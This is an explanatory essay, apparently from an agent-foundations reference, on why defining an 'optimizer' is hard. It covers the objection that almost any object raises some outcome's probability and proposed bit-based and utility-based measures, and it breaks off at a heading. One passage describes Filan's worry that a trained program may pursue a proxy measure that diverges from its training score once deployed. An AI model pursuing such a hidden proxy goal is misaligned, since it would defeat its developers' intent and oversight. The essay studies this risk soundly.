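# Why almost everything makes some states more likely, and the problem of defining an optimizer

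## What the word "optimizer" is meant to pick out

In agent foundations, the theoretical study of goals, agents and rational choice, an optimizer is a part of the world that pushes events toward some goal. People and chess programs are optimizers in this sense, and most writers would include natural selection, though it has no mind. The field has no accepted definition of the word. The simplest candidate is that an optimizer is anything that makes some states of the world more likely than they would otherwise be. Stones and bottle caps seem to meet that condition too, and in much of the later work researchers have looked for a further condition that would exclude them.

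The modern form of the idea owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence and rationality. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls that he had been contrasting human intelligence with natural selection, which does not look ahead. Then, for a science-fiction story, he invented a physical effect, similar to a device he called an Outcome Pump, that narrowed the range of possible outcomes without thought or evolution. If the effect made an event C certain, then the earlier event B that leads to C had to happen too, and so did whatever leads to B. He looked for what intelligence, natural selection and this effect had in common, and settled on "a process that squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible."

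Yudkowsky avoids defining optimizers as things that achieve goals because "goal" is a word about minds. Electrons have no goals, and people who hear the word picture something that wants things. They then ask whether one goal is wiser than another, or whether the thing chose its goal freely, and those questions make no sense for an Outcome Pump. Describing optimizers in terms of probabilities avoids these questions. A biologist can say which gene variants natural selection makes more common, and a programmer can say which results a program makes more common, without taking a position on what has a mind. The simple definition is looser than Yudkowsky's phrase, because he means a large rise in the probability of a small set of states and the simple definition accepts any rise.

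The same essay also describes something much more specific, a machine that takes in sensory information, sends out motor instructions, and uses a model to link possible actions to possible outcomes. Such a machine would count as an optimizer under nearly any definition, but natural selection has none of those parts. The word has had both the wide and the narrow meaning ever since. In *Selection vs Control*, Demski (2019) wanted to split the term for a related reason. He thought it conflated selection, roughly a search among candidate solutions, with control, roughly the steering of a single process as it runs. He gave examples of the difference but said he had no precise formal statement of it.

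Dovetail's *Optimization*, a glossary page from a research group in agent foundations, distinguishes several terms. Optimization is the general phenomenon. An optimizer is a particular region of a system that is responsible for the optimization, where such a region exists. An agent is a special kind of optimizer, one that is "trying" to bring the changes about. The page adds that researchers don't agree on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively. In *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?* (2026), a reader of LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, asked whether the community had an accepted threshold. The reply was that defining one was still an open research question.

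### What a definition would be for

One aim is to make an intuition exact. Altair (2023), in *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, imagines a person who reads a manual, drives to a store and buys an oddly shaped piece of metal to repair a tractor. Some time later, a huge quantity of corn grows nearby. A detached observer who had never heard of tractors would see nothing remarkable at first, but could tell from the corn that the earlier events were not random. Altair wants a theory of what that observer has noticed.

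A definition would also help us infer causes from their products. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, describes alien machinery adrift in space, with cables that are flexible superconductors carrying enormous currents at high temperature. An engineer could recognize the cables as an extraordinarily good way to move electricity, and so suspect that some optimizer produced them, without knowing what the electricity was for.

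Daniel Filan, who works on AI safety, wants to be able to tell from a program's code whether it optimizes, before anyone runs it. He worries about trained programs in particular. A training procedure searches for a program that earns a high score, and the program it finds may itself search for actions that do well by some other measure, one that happened to track the score during training. Outside training, actions that do well by that measure can score badly. A test that requires running the program and watching what it does comes too late for his purpose.

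### Seven test cases

Proposals are easier to judge against fixed examples. The verdicts that follow are common intuitions, and some of them are firmer than others.

A stone in a stream causes sand to settle behind it, forming a small bank that would not otherwise exist. Almost nobody would call the stone an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps the water in when somebody knocks the bottle over. Most people would not call the cap an optimizer either, though they would say so more hesitantly, because the cap serves a purpose, even if that purpose is its designer's. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay calls objects of this kind "optimized", and an object can be optimized without being an optimizer. The essay's example is the Toyota Corolla, a car of roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange those atoms would give a working vehicle, and the designers had to find one of them, so the Corolla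 is optimized, though not optimal, since better cars are possible.

A ball released anywhere on the sides of a valley rolls to the bottom. In everyday speech the ball is not an optimizer, but some specialists use the word more broadly. Altair treats space probes that roll to the bottom of a crater as a very simple optimizing system, and reserves "agent" for something stronger.

The liver breaks down toxins and makes proteins. Without it, its owner would die and stop earning, so a working liver makes a healthy bank balance much more likely. The usual view is that the liver nevertheless does not optimize the bank balance, and Filan uses the case as a counterexample to simple definitions of an optimizer. Someone who takes this view can still hold that the liver optimizes the chemistry of the blood.

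People disagree about whether a thermostat or a tree is an optimizer. A thermostat switches the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when the room is warmer. Some people are inclined to call it an optimizer because it has a target and responds to departures from it, while others are inclined not to because it is a switch with a temperature sensor. A tree grows toward its full size, and keeps doing so after someone strips off a piece of bark or cuts a branch, but no part of it is obviously optimizing the rest.

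Few people would dispute that a chess program is an optimizer. In *Optimization*, an encyclopedia entry last revised in May 2026, Yudkowsky compares the program Stockfish with a ball on a complicated mountain. To predict where the ball will end up, you follow it downhill step by step until it gets stuck in a pit, but to predict how the game will end, you only need to know that Stockfish's moves tend to lead to positions in which it has won. He concludes that Stockfish is "more of an optimizer" than the ball, which allows that the ball may be one to a small degree.

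### Outcomes, probabilities and preferences

An outcome is one of the possible end states being compared, described at a stated level of detail. A chess game has three outcomes if only the result matters, and an immense number if each final position counts as a separate outcome. The level of detail affects what can be predicted. A human playing Stockfish can predict that they will lose, but has little idea what the final position will be.

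A probability distribution gives each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The simple definition needs two distributions. Let *p* stand for the probabilities with the thing present, and *q* for the baseline distribution, the probabilities in a comparison case where the thing is absent, inactive or replaced by something else. A thing then meets the simple definition if there is some outcome *x* for which

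*p*(*x*) > *q*(*x*).

Any difference between *p* and *q* is a probability shift. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of ways to quantify optimization, *q* may represent either what an observer believes would happen if nobody acted or what would follow from some default action.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worse to better, which nothing so far has done. The ranking must be consistent, so that if A ranks below B and B below C, then A ranks below C. It must also cover every pair of outcomes, though it may contain ties. For the probes in the crater, lower positions are better. Altair prefers to drop the word "preference" because it suggests an agent with the ranking in mind, and a crater has no mind.

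An ordering is enough to say whether things have improved, but not to make choices under risk, as an example in the discussion beneath *Towards Measures of Optimisation* shows. Suppose five outcomes rank, from worst to best, A, B, C, D, E. One gamble gives a 30% chance of B and a 70% chance of D, and another gives a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of E. To tell which gamble is better, we need a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is. If the outcomes score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, both gambles have an average of 2.4. If E scores 5 instead, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but the second gamble is better, with an average of 3.0. If E scores 3.5, the ranking is still the same, but the second gamble is worse, with an average of 2.1.

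The zero point and the unit of a utility function are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling every score and adding seven leaves every choice between gambles unchanged. Ratios between differences do have meaning, for instance that the step from D to E is twice the step from C to D. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* therefore treats any measure of optimization that changes with the unit or the zero point as very questionable.

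The remaining tools come from information theory. The surprisal of an outcome is the base-two logarithm of one over its probability, in bits. An outcome with probability one half carries 1 bit of surprise, an outcome with probability one quarter carries 2, and a certainty carries none. Entropy is the average surprisal over a whole distribution:

*H*(*p*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ (1/*p*(*x*)).

Suppose a room will be either warm or cold at midnight. With no heating, each outcome has a 0.5 chance, and the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two outcomes. With a heater, the chances are 0.8 for warm and 0.2 for cold, and the entropy falls to 0.72 bits, which means the result is easier to guess.

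The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average extra surprise for an observer who expects *q* when the true probabilities are *p*:

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ (*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)).

It is zero when the distributions are the same and positive otherwise. For the room,

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = 0.8 log₂ (0.8/0.5) + 0.2 log₂ (0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.54 − 0.26 = 0.28 bits.

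Swap the two distributions and the answer changes:

*D*(*q*‖*p*) = 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log₂ (0.5/0.2) ≈ −0.34 + 0.66 = 0.32 bits.

The two values differ because one averages over nights with the heater and the other over nights without it. An observer who expects the heated room but gets the unheated one finds it cold half the time, and each cold night is more surprising than it would be to someone who expected even odds. So a KL divergence means little until the order of the two distributions is clear. It also doesn't depend on which state is preferred. A broken air conditioner that left the room cold with probability 0.8 would give the same 0.28 bits as the heater.

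To bring value back in, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures optimization in bits, using the baseline probability of an outcome at least as good under a given ordering. He relates this measure to entropy in physics. Suppose that a single switch decides whether the world survives and nobody knows which way it is set. A device that forces the switch to the safe position removes one bit of uncertainty about it. The second law of thermodynamics then requires at least one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. Total physical entropy has not fallen, but the world is in better order relative to what people care about, which does not include the photon.

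### What a good definition should do

The word "optimizer" should exclude something. If it applied to everything, it would have probability 1, and learning that something is an optimizer would give us zero bits of information.

A definition should also agree with the clear cases. One that excluded the chess program or included the stone would describe something other than an optimizer. Intuition doesn't settle whether the thermostat and the tree are optimizers, so a good definition might reasonably decide those cases. The ball lies somewhere between the clear cases and the open ones. Altair accepts that a broad concept will include it, but anyone who shares Filan's worry about trained programs has reason to want a narrower concept.

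A third requirement is that the definition should not presuppose the agent it is supposed to find. The method in *Measuring Optimization Power* starts from the preference ordering of the agent or process in question. This works for measuring the strength of a known chess program. For an unknown object it leaves the hardest part undone, because an observer would have to know what the object is after to learn whether it is after anything. Yudkowsky suggests using some of the evidence to infer the ordering and the rest to test it. The ending "-er" can mislead in a similar way, by implying that something is doing the optimizing. *Optimizer*, another page of the Dovetail glossary, warns against assuming this whenever a system undergoes optimization. It proposes comparing two states of the system that differ only in one region. If one leads to improvement and the other does not, that is good evidence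 that the optimization belongs to that region.

Finally, a person who does not already know the answer should be able to check whether the definition applies. The check can be approximate. In a 2008 essay, Yudkowsky grants that nobody can measure optimization exactly outside small formal domains, and defends the concept as an ideal for rougher measures to approximate. But the definition must specify what to look at, and the purposes behind it conflict on this point. Filan wants to look at code. Natural selection has no code and, as Altair notes, no target written down anywhere, so a test that requires reading a target from the mechanism would exclude one of the three cases from which Yudkowsky drew the general idea.

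## Why almost every object makes some outcomes more likely

The triviality objection is that nearly every physical thing meets the simple definition, so the definition doesn't distinguish optimizers from other things. The argument for it uses only arithmetic and has two parts. First, an object with any influence at all must make some outcome more likely. Second, whatever that influence is, we can find a goal it serves.

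### Any influence raises some probability

Since *p* (with the object) and *q* (without it) each add up to 1, the differences between them add up to zero:

Σ (*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)) = 1 − 1 = 0.

If *p* and *q* differ anywhere, at least one of the differences *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*) is not zero. The differences sum to zero, so any negative difference must be cancelled by one or more positive ones. There is therefore an outcome with *p*(*x*) > *q*(*x*), which the object has made more likely, and this is all the simple definition requires.

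Suppose a leaf floating down a stream passes a certain point on the left or the right, each with probability 0.5. A stone placed a little to the right of center raises the probability of "left" to 0.8. If the stone were somewhere that made "left" less likely, it would make "right" more likely, so it favors one of the two outcomes wherever it is, unless it has no effect on the probabilities. Taking the stone out also makes an outcome more likely, because the probability of "right" rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If an optimizer is anything that makes some outcome more likely, then the stone is an optimizer, and so is the gap it leaves, provided a gap counts as a thing.

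Requiring a large shift would not separate the stone from the heater in the earlier example, because both shift the probability from 0.5 to 0.8. The resulting entropy of 0.72 bits and the KL divergence are therefore also the same. Any test that uses only *p* and *q* must treat the two alike, wherever it sets the threshold. Treating optimization as a matter of degree doesn't separate them either, because the degree is the same. Counting a heater with a thermostat as an optimizer but not the stone requires information that the two distributions don't contain.

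Whether an object makes some outcomes more likely also depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. If the stone is exactly in the middle of the stream, the leaf passes through the left half or the right half with probability 0.5 each, just as it would without the stone. If we instead divide the stream into three channels, the leaf takes the left, middle and right channels with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 without the stone, and 0.5, 0 and 0.5 with the stone blocking the middle. The stone now makes two outcomes more likely. Merging outcomes can hide a shift in probability but cannot create one, so more things meet the definition when we describe the end states more finely.

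### A goal chosen after the fact

Requiring a goal does not exclude the stone, or anything else the simple definition let in, if we may choose the objective function freely. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* describes a family of definitions that include a goal. Under these, a system optimizes an objective function (in effect, a utility function) to the extent that the function reaches much higher values than it would if the system did not exist or did some other random thing.

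To construct the goal, look at which outcomes the object made more likely. Give each of them a utility of 1, and give every other outcome 0. The expected utility with the object present then exceeds the expected utility without it by

Σ (*p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*)), summed over the outcomes the object favors.

This gain is the sum of all the rises in probability, which statisticians call the total variation distance between *p* and *q*. It is positive whenever the two distributions differ. For the leaf, "left" scores 1 and "right" scores 0, so the expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. No other utility function with scores between 0 and 1 gives a larger gain, because raising the score of an outcome that became less likely, or lowering the score of one that became more likely, would reduce it. So this utility function describes the goal that the object serves best on that scale, but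 we chose it only after seeing which outcomes the object made more likely.

The word "much" in the definitions that Filan describes does not prevent this, because the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. If "left" scores 1,000, the stone's gain is 300. The measure in MacDermott and Fox's *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) has a related problem, because its result for a known utility function depends on the function's scale.

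A chess program warms the processor it runs on, which makes a warm computer more likely, so under the definition it optimizes for heat as well as victory. Filan gives a better example in the discussion beneath his post. A reader had proposed calling bottle caps and livers "downstream from an optimizer", while keeping the comparison with a world where the object is missing. Filan answered that the earth's crust would then be downstream from an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns, because there would be fewer Holiday Inns without the crust.

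Requiring the object to do nearly as well as it could would not help much either. Filan observes that, given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to imagine anything his liver could do that would leave him with a much higher bank balance. His liver would therefore meet this requirement if the outcome were a high bank balance.

The arithmetic means that almost every object influences some outcome, and a free choice of utility function means that we can almost always find a goal the object serves. Most proposed repairs tighten the requirement on either the influence or the goal. *The ground of optimization* requires a stronger kind of influence, a tendency to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small set of targets despite disturbances. A single nudge to a single leaf does not demonstrate this tendency. MacDermott and Fox restrict the goal, and their measure can be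 used to score a system against either a known utility function or a stated class of candidates. Unusually, *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) restricts both. It uses the word "optimizer" only for systems whose internal structure searches through possibilities for those that do well by some objective. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in, but it does not count as an optimizer because it runs no such search.

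### What "almost" leaves out

Some objects don't meet the simple definition because *p* and *q* are the same for them. The clearest examples are objects that cannot affect the outcomes we are comparing. Nothing travels faster than light, so a stone that falls on Mars cannot affect anything on Earth for at least three minutes, including a leaf that passes in the next minute. Whether an object is isolated in this way depends on which outcomes we compare and when they happen.

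Other objects have an effect that something else would have produced anyway. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows this idea from a thought experiment in moral philosophy, which was designed to refute the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. In the usual version, Alice decides for herself to kill Bob, and never learns that somebody was ready to force her if she had decided against it. She could not have avoided killing him, yet she seems responsible. Similarly, a chess program might win 99% of its games while an equally strong program is ready to take over if the first is missing. Removing the first program would leave the chance of winning at 0.99. If the only outcomes counted are win, draw and loss, the first program fails the simple definition.

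This exception is awkward for the definition, because it excludes one of the few uncontroversial optimizers while the stone still counts as one. If we described the outcomes in more detail, the program would probably count again, since the standby would choose different moves and reach different final positions. But it would count because of the particular positions it reaches, whereas we called it an optimizer because it wins.

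An object's effects can also cancel out. If the stone pushes leaves to the left and the eddy behind it draws exactly as many back, the stone disturbs the path of every leaf but leaves the probabilities at 0.5. So the claim that any causal influence makes some outcomes more likely is slightly too strong, although exact cancellation is rare and a more detailed description of the outcomes will usually show a shift.

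The last exception concerns systems that mix until their starting state no longer matters. Suppose a series of rapids lies below the stone, and each one carries the leaf to the other side of the stream with probability 0.3. After one set of rapids the probability of "left" is

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

Each further set of rapids shrinks the distance from 0.5 to 40% of what it was, so the probability falls to 0.548 after the second set and to about 0.50003 after the tenth. Nobody watching from below the tenth set could tell that the stone was there. But 0.50003 is still more than 0.5, so the stone still counts as an optimizer under a definition without a threshold. The shift disappears completely only in the limit of infinitely many sets, or if one set sends the leaf either way with equal probability.

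Dovetail's *Defining optimization* describes a puzzle about ergodic systems, whose paths eventually spread out over all the available states. In some sense optimization is impossible in such a system, because the system never stays in a narrow set of states for good. Yet physical laws are often ergodic, and we regularly see what looks like optimization in physical systems. *Defining optimization* suggests that optimization may be a temporary property of a path. If so, a claim that something makes an outcome more likely is incomplete without a time.

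### Any behavior maximizes some utility function

A matching result in decision theory is that any behavior maximizes some utility function. It came to prominence in an argument over a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions acts as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that the theorem does not prove that a sufficiently competent agent must pursue goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his reasoning as follows. All behavior maximizes some utility function, but not all behavior is goal-directed, so maximizing a utility function does not imply being goal-directed. The comment accepts this argument as technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between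 consistency and goals.

The premise about "any behavior" is easy to prove if the utility function may apply to whole histories, meaning complete records of what an agent observed and did. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that an agent could have a utility function that rates its actual history higher than any other. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also from AI Impacts, gives the example of a creature that just twitches. The creature might assign a utility of 1 to whatever it actually does, or it might be indifferent between all outcomes, so that every possible action is equally good and therefore best. Both descriptions also fit a stone, much as Daniel Dennett's lectern could be said to want only to stay where it is.

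A stronger version covers a policy, a rule that specifies an agent's action in every state, including states it never reaches. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves in one line that every policy is optimal for some reward function. The function gives the agent 0 for any action the policy might take in that state and −1 for any other action. An agent that follows the policy scores 0 in total, and no agent can score more. If the policy is deterministic, it is the only optimal one, so the result doesn't rely on the trivial solution of rewarding every action equally.

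The construction uses penalties because rewards for following the policy can make a different policy optimal. Suppose the agent gets 1 for each action that matches the policy and 0 for each that does not, in a game that lasts three steps if the agent follows the policy but ten if it deviates on the first step. Following the policy throughout scores 3, while deviating only on the first step scores 9. With penalties, following the policy scores 0 and each deviation subtracts 1, however long the game lasts.

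*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already used a similar construction, in which an AI system is rewarded every few steps if and only if its history belongs to the set of all histories in which it behaves as its user intends. If that set is not empty, the optimal policies for this reward function produce only good behavior. The paper calls the example trivial, and then considers whether a model could represent such a function or learn it from a reasonable amount of data. The ease of constructing a utility function is a problem for anyone trying to define an optimizer, but it is mildly encouraging to a designer, who still has to find a function simple enough to use.

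All of these constructions depend on how finely we distinguish outcomes. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, and pays a penny for each swap. After three swaps they have the drink they started with and three pennies fewer. No utility function over drinks fits these preferences, because tea would have to score higher than coffee, coffee higher than cocoa, and cocoa higher than tea. But if tea at noon and tea at one o'clock are different outcomes, they can have different scores, and the behavior maximizes a utility function. The theorem's consistency conditions rule out behavior only once we have decided which outcomes count as the same. Requiring the utility function to depend only on the current state removes some of the freedom to fit one to any behavior, but most of that freedom returns if the state includes a record of everything the agent has done.

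### How serious trivial targets are

*Defining optimization* lists "trivial optimization targets" among its difficult cases. Whatever path a system takes, someone could claim that it was optimizing for exactly that outcome. The page compares this to the result about choices. It does not present the idea as a serious challenge to definitions of optimization, but says that a good definition has to clarify the matter.

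Suppose ten leaves pass the stone, and all go left except the third and the eighth. We could call that exact sequence the stone's goal, and the stone does make it nearly seven times more likely, raising its probability from about 0.0010 to 0.0067. But this goal doesn't help us predict where the eleventh leaf will go, and the next ten leaves will almost certainly not repeat the pattern. We could exclude it by requiring people to name the goal before the trial, or by requiring the goal to be much shorter than the record of what happened.

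However, "leaves go left" passes both tests. It is about as short as a goal can be, and anyone who has watched the first ten leaves can name it before the next ten arrive. The stone will then make that outcome more likely, as predicted. The bottle cap is an even clearer case, since its designers chose its goal before the cap existed. *Defining optimization* treats the bottle cap as a difficult case separate from trivial targets. It also treats simple systems that settle into a resting state separately, and accepts that they are optimizers, though boring ones. Trivial targets look easy to deal with partly because Dovetail discusses the harder parts of the triviality objection under other headings.

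Dovetail's glossary page on optimization defines an optimizing system as one whose path goes up "a given state ordering". If a system never returns to an earlier state, we can rank its states in the order it visits them, and its path then goes up at every step. Every such system is therefore an optimizing system unless the definition restricts which orderings are allowed.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) doubts that we can restrict which goals count without making an arbitrary choice. Separating meaningful goals from meaningless ones requires a further principle, and the paper claims that for nearly all systems the result then depends on a reference point that we could equally well have chosen differently. A commenter on Filan's post notes that, without some penalty for complexity, we could only describe a thing as a maximizer of its own specific physical effects, and wonders whether to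 measure complexity relative to the describer's concepts. For a layperson, "health optimizer" is a simple description of the liver, and the list of its chemical functions is a complicated one. For a medical scientist the list is simple too, and it is the better description because it is more accurate. The liver's goal would then depend on who is describing it.

How much this worry matters depends on the target. A standard result in information theory says that the lengths of the shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between them. A typical record of a million leaves passing the stone takes about 720,000 bits to write down, at 0.72 bits per leaf, and no ordinary change of language will make it nearly as short as "left". Dovetail's confidence therefore seems justified for targets that merely copy out what happened. For the liver,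 the candidates are blood chemistry, health and a bank balance, which all have short descriptions, so a change of language can change the answer.

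## Fixing the goal in advance and counting bits

One way to limit the choice of goals is to make people name the goal before the trial. Yudkowsky's measure, from *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a goal of this kind, in the form of a ranking of the outcomes. The score, in bits, depends on how high in the ranking the actual outcome came. To calculate it, add up the baseline probabilities of the outcome that happened and of every outcome that ranks level with it or above it. If *Q*(*x*) is the total for outcome *x*, the score is

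log₂ (1/*Q*(*x*)).

Suppose there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a process achieves the third best. Three outcomes are at least that good, so *Q*, the baseline chance of doing at least that well, is 3/1,024. The score is log₂(1,024/3), or about 8.4 bits. The best outcome would score 10 bits and the worst would score 0. Each extra bit means that *Q* is half as large. Yudkowsky takes a logarithm because these chances can be extremely small. For example, someone would have to shuffle the letters of a book far more than a trillion times to get a play as good as Shakespeare's.

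The score measures how unlikely a result at least as good would be by chance, rather than counting successes. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization*, Altair ranks the outcomes of three fair coin flips by the number of heads. Three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because half of the possible sequences contain at least two.

### The stone's score

For the stone, let "left" rank above "right". The baseline chance of "left" is 0.5, so a leaf that goes left scores 1 bit. A leaf that goes right scores 0, because both outcomes are at least as good as "right". With the stone in place, the average score is

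0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 bits.

Without the stone, the average is 0.5 bits, so a positive score doesn't show that anything influenced the leaf. The average for pure chance also rises with the number of equally likely outcomes. It is about 1.1 bits for eight outcomes and approaches 1.44 bits as the number grows. Altair notes that the state in the middle of the ranking scores one bit, though he would have expected the average state to score zero. He mainly uses differences between scores, which avoids the problem. For the stone, the difference is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 bits, which is still positive.

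Fixing the goal in advance does block targets chosen after the fact. In the earlier example, ten leaves all went left except the third and the eighth. Someone who picks that exact sequence as the goal afterwards can claim 10 bits, because it was one of 1,024 equally likely sequences under the baseline. They could claim the same for any other sequence, with or without the stone. In a continuous system the claim would be infinite, as Altair points out in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, because any exact final state has a baseline probability of zero. Someone who has to name the goal beforehand and chooses "as many leaves on the left as possible" gets 4.2 bits for eight leaves, and only 0.7 bits for five, the average number without the stone.

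But "left" is a goal that anyone could name in advance, and the stone makes leaves more likely to go left. A high threshold would not exclude the stone, because its score grows with the number of leaves. The stone scores 30.7 bits if 80 of 100 leaves go left, and about 278,000 bits if 800,000 of a million do. If random legal moves would beat a certain chess player once in a billion games, a chess program that beats the same player scores about 30 bits, slightly less than the stone with a hundred leaves.

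Yudkowsky also describes the score as how surprised we should be by an outcome if there were no optimizer, and concludes that a high score is strong evidence of an optimizer. A commenter on his post objected that this repeats a common mistake about p-values. If we know that any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would do that well only once in 1,024 trials. The strength of the evidence depends on how probable the actual result is under each hypothesis. Suppose the alternative to chance is a person with a net who wants every leaf to go left and rarely misses one. Eighty leaves out of a hundred going left would be very surprising by chance, but it would also be surprising with the person there, and a stone explains the result better than either chance or the person does.

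Altair makes this kind of comparison explicitly for a coin that lands heads twenty times in a row. He gives a prior probability of 0.999 to a fair coin and 0.0001 to one that always lands heads. A fair coin produces twenty heads in about one in a million trials, so after seeing them we should think the trick coin is about a hundred times more likely than the fair one. No comparable hypothesis explains an irregular sequence, because a coin built to produce that particular sequence would have a tiny prior probability. With this reasoning, we can detect a process that isn't random even when nobody named a target beforehand. But the process in this example is a trick coin, and most people wouldn't call that an optimizer any more than they would the stone.

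### From rankings to utilities

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, raised several objections to Yudkowsky's measure in 2012. One, which he credits to a commenter named Tim Tyler, is that the score depends on the size of the set of outcomes. Suppose a program has to print a whole number, the smaller the better, and it prints 0. The program scores 33 bits if the printer can handle ten digits and 66 if the printer can handle twenty, although the problem is no harder.

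Armstrong also asked how to score a gamble. Among eight equally likely outcomes with utilities from 0 to 7, the best scores 3 bits, the second best 2 bits and the fourth best 1 bit. An even chance of the best and the fourth best has an average score of 2 bits, the same as a certainty of the second best. If the best outcome is worth ten trillion instead of 7, the gamble is much better than the certainty. If the second best is also raised, to ten trillion minus one, the certainty is much better than the gamble. The scores are the same in all three cases because the ranking of the outcomes doesn't change.

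In 2023 Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had surveyed the existing proposals in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, looked for a measure that takes utilities into account. It would depend on the baseline distribution *q*, the distribution *p* that an action produces, and a utility function *u*. They set six formal conditions:

- Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
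- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score unchanged.
- The score is zero if *p* and *q* have the same expected utility.
- Of two distributions, the one with the higher expected utility has the higher score.
- The score of a mixture of two distributions is the weighted average of their scores.

The condition on mixtures holds exactly when we can score each outcome separately and then take the average. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel modeled it on information theory, where entropy is the average surprisal of the outcomes. They also informally required the measure to be "interesting and not weird". An interesting measure would give insights that are hard to get directly from utilities, and a weird one might change drastically because of an outcome that never happens.

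Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the condition on mixtures but not the one on expected utility. In one counterexample, three equally likely outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4. One action makes the middle outcome certain, so its expected utility is 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so its score is log₂ (3/2), or 0.58 bits. Another action gives an even chance of the best and worst outcomes. Its expected utility is only 2, but its score is higher, at half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits. The measure can also jump when utilities change slightly. If the utility of the worst outcome rises from 2.99 to 3, it ties with the middle outcome, and the middle outcome's score drops from 0.58 bits to 0.

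They then proved that a measure meets all six conditions if and only if it has the form

*a* × (Σ *p*(*x*)*u*(*x*) − Σ *q*(*x*)*u*(*x*)).

This is the gain in expected utility multiplied by a positive scale factor *a*, which may depend on *q* and *u* but not on *p*. This follows because the condition on mixtures makes the score the average of some number attached to each outcome. Those numbers must rank every gamble in the same order as the utilities do, since a higher expected utility always means a higher score. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem then implies that the two sets of numbers differ only in their unit and zero point. The unit is *a*, and the zero point must make the baseline's score zero.

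One way to choose *a* is to divide the gain by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. If "left" is worth 1 and "right" is worth 0, the stone scores 0.3. But if we add a third outcome, worth −999, that never happens with or without the stone, the difference becomes 1,000 and the stone's score falls to 0.0003. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel wanted to avoid this kind of weirdness.

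Their result leaves anyone who accepts the six conditions with expected utility and a choice of unit. They call this moderately strong evidence that no such measure can also be interesting, though a more subtle choice of *a* might still be useful. They also didn't settle how scores should combine over a series of events. Shannon's measure of information adds up over independent events, and they suggest looking for a similar rule for optimization.

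MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel's conditions are open to dispute. One reader imagined a person who wants to maximize income and can either take a menial job or rob someone at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, the conditions require it to score higher, even though the robbery may be harder to pull off. The conditions suit someone who wants to give credit only for useful results, but someone who wants to measure difficulty would reject them.

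Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, suggested a measure that gives up the condition on mixtures and keeps the other five. It starts from the amount of disturbance to the baseline, in the sense of a KL divergence. An action's score is the smallest disturbance that would achieve an expected utility at least as high. In symbols, it is the minimum of

*D*(*q*‖*r*)

over all distributions *r* whose expected utility is at least that of *p*. If an action makes things worse, its score is negative, and its size is the smallest disturbance that would get back to an expected utility as good as the baseline's.

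In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, making the middle outcome certain is a drastic change, because it rules out two outcomes that were each as likely as the middle one. But a gentler change, which gives the outcomes probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, achieves the same expected utility of 3 with a disturbance of only 0.14 bits. The drastic action therefore also scores 0.14 bits, and the rest of its disturbance adds nothing to its score. The even chance of best and worst has a lower expected utility than the baseline and scores about −0.02 bits, so the two actions are now ranked in the right order.

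The stone scores 0.32 bits, because the smallest disturbance that gives "left" a probability of at least 0.8 is the one the stone causes. The stream without the stone scores 0, which improves on Yudkowsky's measure. However, a stone that completely blocked the right side would have an infinite score, because it would give zero probability to an outcome that the baseline allows. The same stone would score 1 bit under Yudkowsky's measure.

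Altair does not think a measure of optimization needs utilities. In his draft, he describes utility functions as a tool for choosing between uncertain prospects, which agents have to do. A ball rolling downhill doesn't make such choices. He works with deterministic systems, in which each starting state leads to a single path, and asks only whether the path goes up the ranking. On this view, the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4 is no objection to Yudkowsky's measure, because Altair is not trying to compare gambles.

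That seems a reasonable defense for deterministic systems, but it doesn't help much with things whose effects are uncertain. For the stone, the choice between rankings and utilities hardly matters, because there are only two outcomes and every utility function that puts "left" above "right" favors a higher chance of "left". Altair's ranking is also an input to the measure, and he doesn't want to rule out any ranking by definition, because we can imagine a process that aims to move up each one.

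### Power, wealth and effort

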